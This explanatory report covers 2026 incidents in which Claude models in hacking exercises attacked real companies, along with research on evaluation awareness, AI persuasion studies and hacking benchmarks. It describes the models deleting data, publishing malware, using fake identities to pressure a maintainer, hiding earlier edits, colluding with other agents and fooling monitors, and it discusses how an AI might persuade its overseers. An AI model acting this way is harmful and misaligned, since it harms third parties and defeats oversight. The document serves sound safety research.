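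All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the string. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do.

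Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, accounts for four of the six runs. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without success, then found the real company's website. It wrote that the site and the 433 users listed there were real. It downloaded their email addresses, read private data and deleted an account, and it stopped only when it lost access. In all four runs, the model recognised that the company was real but never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

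Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, suspected the truth but convinced itself otherwise. It had decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for programs written in Python, expecting its fictional target to install it. Publishing there required an account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. Mythos 5 couldn't find a free number, so it tried to get money for one by using credentials for online payment services and by searching for cryptocurrency, but each attempt failed. Eventually it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

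The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database.

Nobody had told the model to find a phone number or money. It pursued them because its plan required them, much as Carlsmith expected planning systems to pursue power. It could open a free email account, but it could not raise the money to buy a phone number.

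Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that the bot protection on PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it added that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, although they were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model learns mostly from text written before its training ended, so the correct date can look wrong to it.

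The third model, an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and wrote roughly 50,000 tokens on whether this was the real internet. It decided that it was in a sealed replica and that the neighbouring computers were targets for other players. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of bounds and stopped without prompting.

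In its July disclosure, Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different exercise with different clues, and two of the three appeared in only one run each.

### Replaying the decisions

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, revised the July account. It added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and the model broke into a third party's system. This incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic also withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had based those claims on what the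 models wrote.

To test the models' accounts, researchers took the record of a run up to a decision, changed one thing in it, and let the model continue from there many times. Another Claude model simulated the computers' responses where needed. The table shows the share of replays in which each model carried on.

| Model | Change to the record | Carried on, % |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69 |
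| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67 |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23 |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45 |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence that the internet was real | About 45 |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the site was on the public internet | 0 |
| Research model | None | 94.5 |
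| Research model | A made-up company name in place of the real one | 100 |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0 |

The figures are comparable within a model but not between models, because "carrying on" means something different for each. For Opus 4.7, it includes merely reading the real company's pages. For Mythos 5, it means going ahead with the original plan, and for the research model, it means not stopping within ten actions.

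Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack on a real company, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. Better recognition of real systems would not have helped this model, because its problem was that it rarely checked what it was allowed to do.

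Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence but mostly didn't while it was working. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly said so at only 1% of its actions. Leela, the chess network, could similarly find the right move and then not play it. When Mythos 5 saw stronger evidence just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead as often as before. Even after the plain statement that ended the original plan, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

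Carlsmith required a system to use its knowledge in its plans, and in this run Mythos 5 largely failed to do so. It is less clear whether the model was mistaken or hiding what it knew. Anthropic found that the model admitted possible real harm in 27% of its answers when told that the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also suggested that it had doubts it did not write down, but these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew it was being dishonest.

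The research model's decision to stop looks partly like luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. The researchers followed each replay for only ten actions, so it might have stopped later in some of the others. The evidence did affect it, because it never stopped when the company's name was made up. It also seemed willing to give up: when researchers offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it took the offer in every replay soon after losing its target. The replays therefore give little support to the idea that the newest of the three models was reliably the best judge of its situation.

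### A test with internet access by design

The models in the runs that Anthropic disclosed had some excuse, because they had been told that they could not reach the internet. Mythos 5 did not have that excuse in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters against hacking.

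In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

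The exercise may have encouraged this. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But agents also went outside the exercise's scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on a simulated recreation of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less marked results.

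This weakens the explanation Anthropic offered in July. A false statement about internet access can mislead a model, but Mythos 5 reached the same convenient conclusion without being given one.

### How a predictor learns what it is

To doubt that the internet is real, a model must know that it is an AI system and that developers test such systems in simulations. Text prediction can teach it general facts about AI systems and their testing, but the model also has to apply those facts to itself.

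Lukas Berglund and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, tested an early form of this in 2023. They trained language models on descriptions of made-up chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that always answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers told a model to respond as Pangolin and asked it a question in English, without mentioning German. Models could answer in German only if the training text had described Pangolin in many wordings. Larger models did better.

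A model could use the same ability to act on information in its training text about its own testing. Suppose that text included many reports that a certain company tests its models with puzzles about a fictional bank. If the model were later given such a puzzle, it could recognise it as a test without being told. It would also have to identify which company made it, which it can usually do after post-training because developers train models to give their own name and their maker's.

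The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, measures how much of this knowledge a model has. It has more than 13,000 questions, which test whether a model can state facts about itself, recognise its own text, predict its own behaviour and follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is. All 16 models that Laine's team tested did better than chance. Models trained as assistants beat their base versions on the dataset but not on tests of general knowledge, so this training seems to add self-knowledge in particular.

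One part of the dataset measures evaluation awareness with 400 prompts, half from tests and half from real use. The model has to say which are which. One prompt, for example, asks for a lecture on a project-planning method. The task is useful but artificial, because it tells the model to consider whether a prompt is a test. Mythos 5 had to raise the question of what was real itself and keep considering it for hours.

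### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

A model might also distinguish tests from real use internally without saying so. Researchers look for this with probes. To build one, they give the model pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they suggest a test, and calculate the average difference in its internal activity. They then score new prompts by how far the model's activity points in that direction. The usual measure of success is

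$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{real}} > s_{\text{test}})$$

the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from real use scores higher than a randomly chosen test prompt. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how far the AUROC of each model's best layer was from 0.5, and found that this distance grew with model size along a power law. They argued that the power law would let people forecast the ability in larger models.

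The forecast can't hold indefinitely, because the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. The evidence within each family of models was also limited, since the main families other than Google's Gemma 3 had only one or two sizes each. Alibaba's Qwen models didn't fit the trend, and Chaudhary's team left them out of the main analysis, citing reports that their training data had included benchmark questions.

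Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added the Qwen models back and tested more sizes. Their AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In Gemma 2, an older family than the one Chaudhary's team had tested, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. The highest score, 0.87, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. When Manek asked that model whether prompts came from tests, 51% of its usable answers were right.

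Manek also checked whether the Qwen models had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of a question, they could not reproduce the rest, and the test questions were less predictable to them than similar questions from the same dataset. This makes simple memorisation unlikely, though the models could still have learned from general writing about AI tests. Both studies chose the best layer using the test prompts, which can inflate the scores. There may be a rough upward trend across families, but a universal law would also have to fit Qwen and Gemma 2.

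A high score may also reflect the format of a prompt. Many tests use multiple-choice questions and tidy wording, while real users ramble and make typing errors, so a probe or a model can separate the two without a concept of a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain how they told tests from real use. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons cited format or artificial-looking details. In models with around 12 billion, about 60% did, and roughly 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known test or inferring the prompt's purpose.

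A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a second method supported the same conclusion. Singh and Chaudhary estimated how much each token contributed to a model's verdict. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total in the smaller of two Microsoft Phi-3 models and about 45% in the larger one, which suggests that the larger model's verdict depended on more of the prompt.

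### One family from base model to post-training

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau investigated which training produces the ability. They studied the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models with public checkpoints from each stage of training. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt tells the model it is talking to a real user and the second tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the probe could separate real conversations from the questions in an honesty test.

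The probe could already do this in the base models. It did better after the models had learned to imitate example answers, and its performance changed little after that. The direction it found was almost identical at every later stage, but differed noticeably from the one in the base model. Predicting text is therefore enough to produce the basic distinction. This is plausible because the text that follows an exam question differs from the text that follows a casual request, so telling the two apart helps a model predict what comes next.

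The researchers also had GPT-5.4 judge how often the models' answers to the honesty test showed any sign of knowing that it was a test:

| Stage of training | Olmo 3 7B, % | Olmo 3 32B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After imitating example answers | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| After training to reason at length | 3.2 | 6.1 |

The models rarely mentioned a test at any stage, and the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were barely more likely than others to produce such remarks. In six models from four families, the correlation between probe scores and these remarks never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction did about as well as the probe's. But when the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the test side of the probe's direction, most of the models they tried mentioned being tested more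 often, and one did so in most of its answers.

The study shows that a model can carry information about being tested without writing about it. It doesn't show that the models behave differently because of that information. Telling an honesty test from ordinary chats is far easier than deciding whether a remote computer is part of an exercise, so Mythos 5's difficulties are compatible with good results on tests like these.

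Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to expect simulations. Claude practises many tasks on mock websites and applications, so Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when in doubt. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it reasoned, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so reward does not seem to have encouraged it.

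Anthropic also released Mythos 5 without training it on tasks that were impossible by design and rewarded only accepting failure. It had trained another version on these tasks, but staff found the released version more usable. Researchers later returned to a checkpoint from the middle of training and continued from there with more of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the resulting model's median score was 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

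### Why the skill cuts both ways

The usual worry is that evaluation awareness could defeat a safety test without any hacking. If a model refuses to cheat only when it recognises a test, it would pass and its developer would release it. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator has already declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

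In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, Mythos 5 behaved worse because it treated real systems as part of a test. The ability to tell a test from reality would let a dishonest model deceive its testers, but a well-intentioned model needs it to know when an exercise has started to harm someone and it should stop. The research model stopped only after it had recognised a real company.

This also complicates the tests developers run after an incident. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They might therefore be safer in the real world than the figures suggest, or they might mistake the real world for a simulation, as Mythos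 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right for models like Mythos 5, whose statements about simulations were often wrong and had little effect on what it did.

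Such statements can mislead overseers too. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The model's claim that everything was simulated had led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted.

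Developers can make safe behaviour depend less on the model's judgment of where it is. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the model finds a working connection, which would show the claim to be false. But the model may not keep following the instruction throughout a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, and in 40% when three turns of its own work came after the reminder.

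## Persuasion experiments with AI and human persuaders

OmegaStar could reach a laboratory's computers only by persuading someone to help. Cicero was not very persuasive, and Mythos 5's fake identities failed to persuade the open-source maintainer. But in three large studies led by Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and AISI, other language models changed people's minds in text chats, and in one study they were more persuasive than champion debaters. It is much less clear whether they could persuade the people who oversee them.

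### How the experiments measured persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model persuasive. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and assigned each a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

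Suppose a model tries to persuade people that Britain should build more nuclear power stations. Afterwards, average agreement is 50 in the control group and 60 among people who talked to the model, so the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five may have moved by 50 while the rest didn't move, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. If a better prompt then raises the effect from 10 points to 12, the model has become 20% more persuasive, but it has moved average opinion only two points further.

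### What made the models more persuasive

The table shows the average gain from each change that the researchers examined.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Automatic choice of the most promising reply, open models | 2.32 |
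| Automatic choice of the most promising reply, leading companies' models | 0.63 |
| Training to imitate 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.26 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

To choose replies automatically, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a network that predicted how far a given reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to shift their opinion most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers count this as post-training and report gains of up to 51% from such methods, although choosing among replies did not change the persuading model's parameters. Training the model to imitate successful conversations did change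 them, but the gain was small enough to be chance.

The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to supply facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to use techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as drawing out the other person's views first or appealing to their moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Telling the model the participant's opinions, age or party helped very little, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments.

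The largest difference in the table, between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, is also the hardest to explain. The two versions probably took about the same amount of computation to pretrain, so the later one must be more persuasive because of something OpenAI did after pretraining. OpenAI keeps its methods secret, so we can't tell whether it was trying to make the model persuasive.

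### AI against debaters and canvassers

These results don't show whether a skilled person would have done better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several classes of human persuader, among them debaters. Across the study, 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The main experiments used ten policy positions that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them best.

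This time, the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. People's answers can change just because they answer the same question twice or spend 15 minutes chatting. Subtracting the control group's change isolates the effect of the arguments.

| Persuaders | Pay and bonuses | Preparation | Effect, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
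| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 a conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £10 a conversation | About 16 hours' paid preparation and 7 hours' practice in all | 9.7 | 4.1 |

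The selected laypeople were the top performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on doorsteps and streets for various causes. The debaters and selected laypeople earned more per conversation the more successful they were relative to AI.

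In coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the researchers compared each group with the AI in its own experiment. The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the experiments. No individual persuader clearly beat the AI average.

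Much of AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models' checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The format matters because people speak roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater could say about 240 words in the time it took to type 54. The experiment also stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. AI might have a smaller advantage in a spoken debate, though AI systems can talk too, and tone of voice and rapport would then also matter.

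Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 study, about two fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

### False claims

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims made by the persuading models, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose. With the prompt to use facts and evidence, 62% of the claims by the newer GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The newer version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.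 In the most persuasive conversations, which shifted opinion by 15.9 points, models made 22 claims on average, and about 30% of them were inaccurate.

The falsehoods may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to keep producing facts runs out of good ones and continues with bad ones. The direct test was weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that made up much more might have been more persuasive, or participants might have noticed the falsehoods.

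Participants probably would not have caught the false claims. In the contest with experts, their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. That distinction is hard to maintain when a reader sees 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and can't tell which are wrong. A model that invents statistics to win an argument also comes close to deceiving by the definition that Park and colleagues applied to Cicero, which doesn't require an intention to lie.

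### From opinions to actions

An AI system that needed human help would have to get people to act, and opinion ratings don't measure whether they do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured action by asking participants to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on another website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, some of whom had only a neutral chat.

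A conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 in March 2026. The difference between the two results doesn't measure progress in AI, because the researchers had also changed the prompts and some of the petitions. In the first experiment, participants also gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus payment to the organisation.

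The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. The prompt to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but came last for signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies came first, at 23.7. These correlations compare conditions, not people, so changing a person's mind could still affect whether they sign. The correlations are also imprecise. With only 15 conditions, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce an estimate near zero, and the eight strategies worked about equally well on signatures, which left little variation to explain.

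The effects on opinions and signatures differed most clearly in who responded. Opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. If this holds more widely, an AI system looking for a human helper would do better to find a sympathiser and persuade them to act than to try to convert an opponent.

AI also beat the canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had collected for over seven years. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that gifts of a few pence are weak evidence about ordinary donations. They are even weaker evidence about whether an employee would break a rule when doing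 so could get them fired.

### Which training produces the skill

The researchers told the models to persuade people, so these studies test the models' ability, not their motives. Kokotajlo asks where that ability comes from, starting with whether training rewards it.

A network can learn much of the material for persuasion by predicting text. To predict campaign leaflets, court judgments and forum arguments, it has to learn the facts people cite, the order in which they make their points and the replies they tend to get. The 2025 study provides some evidence that this matters for persuasion. A range of open models received the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, none chosen for persuasion. Among these models, each tenfold increase in pretraining computation still added 1.83 points.

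Predicting people's replies might also teach a network which arguments different sorts of people are likely to accept, but there is less evidence that models persuade this way. Information about the participant added only 0.43 points. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that language models could argue their side of a debate convincingly, but when they judged debates, their agreement with people was close to chance. Evidently, a model can persuade by presenting many arguments without predicting which one will work.

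Training a model on human approval rewards skills closer to persuasion. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, train a second network to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. If raters overlook certain mistakes, answers with those mistakes earn more reward than answers with mistakes that raters notice.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train two models of 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs. They paid evaluators more for correct judgments and gave them three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output after the training, although it was hardly more often correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong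 answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Although nobody had asked either model to mislead anyone, the reading model learned to back wrong answers with selective or invented quotations. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try but failed on harder cases.

Rewarding engagement, as OmegaStar's makers would, carries a similar risk. Marcus Williams and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to identify and manipulate the few who were susceptible, while treating the others normally. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

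Models can also be trained specifically to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. A small model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and three messages to convince a juror, played by a larger model. The prosecutor's reward came almost entirely from raising the juror's stated probability of convicting. With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, a prosecutor with 8 billion parameters raised that probability to 47% before this training and to 96% after 100 training steps.

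The model achieved this partly by inventing evidence. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the model also invented evidence when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which it had not practised. Some of these claims were lies, because the model could identify them as false when asked. But training also made the models worse at recognising their own inventions, even though the inventions became more obvious.

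Unlike in the political chats, fabrication was associated with greater success here. The prosecutor had only a short list of true facts and could add to it only by making things up, whereas a model arguing about housing policy has plenty of real facts to use. The juror was also an AI system, so the result may not apply to people. Penalising dishonest tactics, combined with guidance and a few honest examples, gave the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty. Developers have a commercial reason to seek this balance because they now train models to negotiate and run businesses.

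A model with 8 billion parameters was enough to match GPT-4o in chats with people, and 100 training steps were enough to sway an artificial juror. These results answer Kokotajlo's questions about model size and length of training for persuasion at this level.

### Could AI persuade its overseers?

The participants in Hackenburg's studies had signed up for a paid chat with a stranger and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. An engineer deciding whether to give an AI system more access, by contrast, has been warned that it may mislead, and can check its claims, ask a colleague, or postpone the decision.

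Each of these advantages should help, though the evidence for them is indirect. A second opinion seems to help a great deal. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) found that an AI with a hidden goal got people to make the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time, but only 30.4% when another AI privately warned them. Overseers can also demand short answers and take their time, which removes the AI's advantage in volume. Even then, the AI would argue about as well as a coached champion debater.

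A warning may not be enough by itself. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues knew that the answers might be wrong and earned more for spotting mistakes, yet training made the model better at getting wrong answers past them. This experiment is the closest of these to real oversight, and its main weakness is that evaluators had only ten minutes for each program. They might have caught most of the errors with an hour, but people who review the work of thousands of AI agents may have even less time than the evaluators did.

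An AI system might need to persuade only one person. If it approached 50 employees, each with an independent 2% chance of agreeing to bend a rule, the chance that at least one would agree is 64%. This is why even small effects on a few people with authority are a concern. But any employee who refused could report the attempt, and a laboratory can require two people to approve the step. None of Hackenburg's three studies tested anyone with authority over an AI system, and an average shift of 13 points on a policy question can't be converted into the chance that someone will hand over a password.

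The other possibility is a small effect on very many people, such as a slight change in voters' support for strict AI rules. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and a lasting shift of even one or two points could decide a close vote. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of this kind in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and advertisements differ from conversations with chatbots.

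Tadepalli's figures for chatbots that text voters are more informative. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied. If each person who replied had moved by 12.9 points, AI's immediate effect on the participants who completed the follow-up, the average shift among everyone contacted would have been about 0.2 points. With the effect that remained months later, the average shift would have been 0.03 points. An AI system that people already consult every day would not have this trouble getting their attention, but the midterm results don't test that case.

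Linch places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch adds that experiments may understate the ability, because ethics rules forbid the methods a dishonest system would use. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and did better than 98% of the forum's human users. In an earlier test by OpenAI, in which paid raters judged similar arguments, the model did better than only about 78%.

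## What Claude Mythos Preview and later models can do as hackers

An AI system that can break into computers has less need to persuade people to let it in. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the general public, largely because it was so good at hacking. Its successor, Mythos 5, is the model that mistook the real internet for a simulation. Openly asking such models to hack in tests is a better way to measure their skill than relying on accidents.

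### The stages of an intrusion and how testers measure them

An intruder usually starts by finding out which computers and programs the target uses. They then look for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what a program should prevent, and write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Once inside one computer, they look for passwords and further flaws that let them into others, until they reach what they came for, such as a customer database. They have to avoid setting off alarms throughout.

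A capture-the-flag exercise tests one or two of these skills on a small, self-contained system. An exploit-writing benchmark tests whether the model can turn a known vulnerability in real software into a working exploit. Many vulnerabilities at first only crash a program, and gaining control of it takes several more steps. A cyber range is a simulated company network in which the model has to link many stages of an attack.

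### Mythos Preview's results

Most capture-the-flag exercises had become too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it solved all 35 exercises that Anthropic ran from a public set called Cybench, in each of ten attempts. No model could complete AISI's harder, expert-level exercises before April 2025, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

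Anthropic built an exploit-writing test from its work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in Firefox 147 but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Each of the test's 250 runs started from one group of crashes that Opus 4.6 found. Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 1%, according to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*. The test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code, so a success would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

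Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two vulnerabilities, which it picked out even when it started from different crashes, so the 72% also isn't the share of vulnerabilities it could exploit. It could exploit four in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

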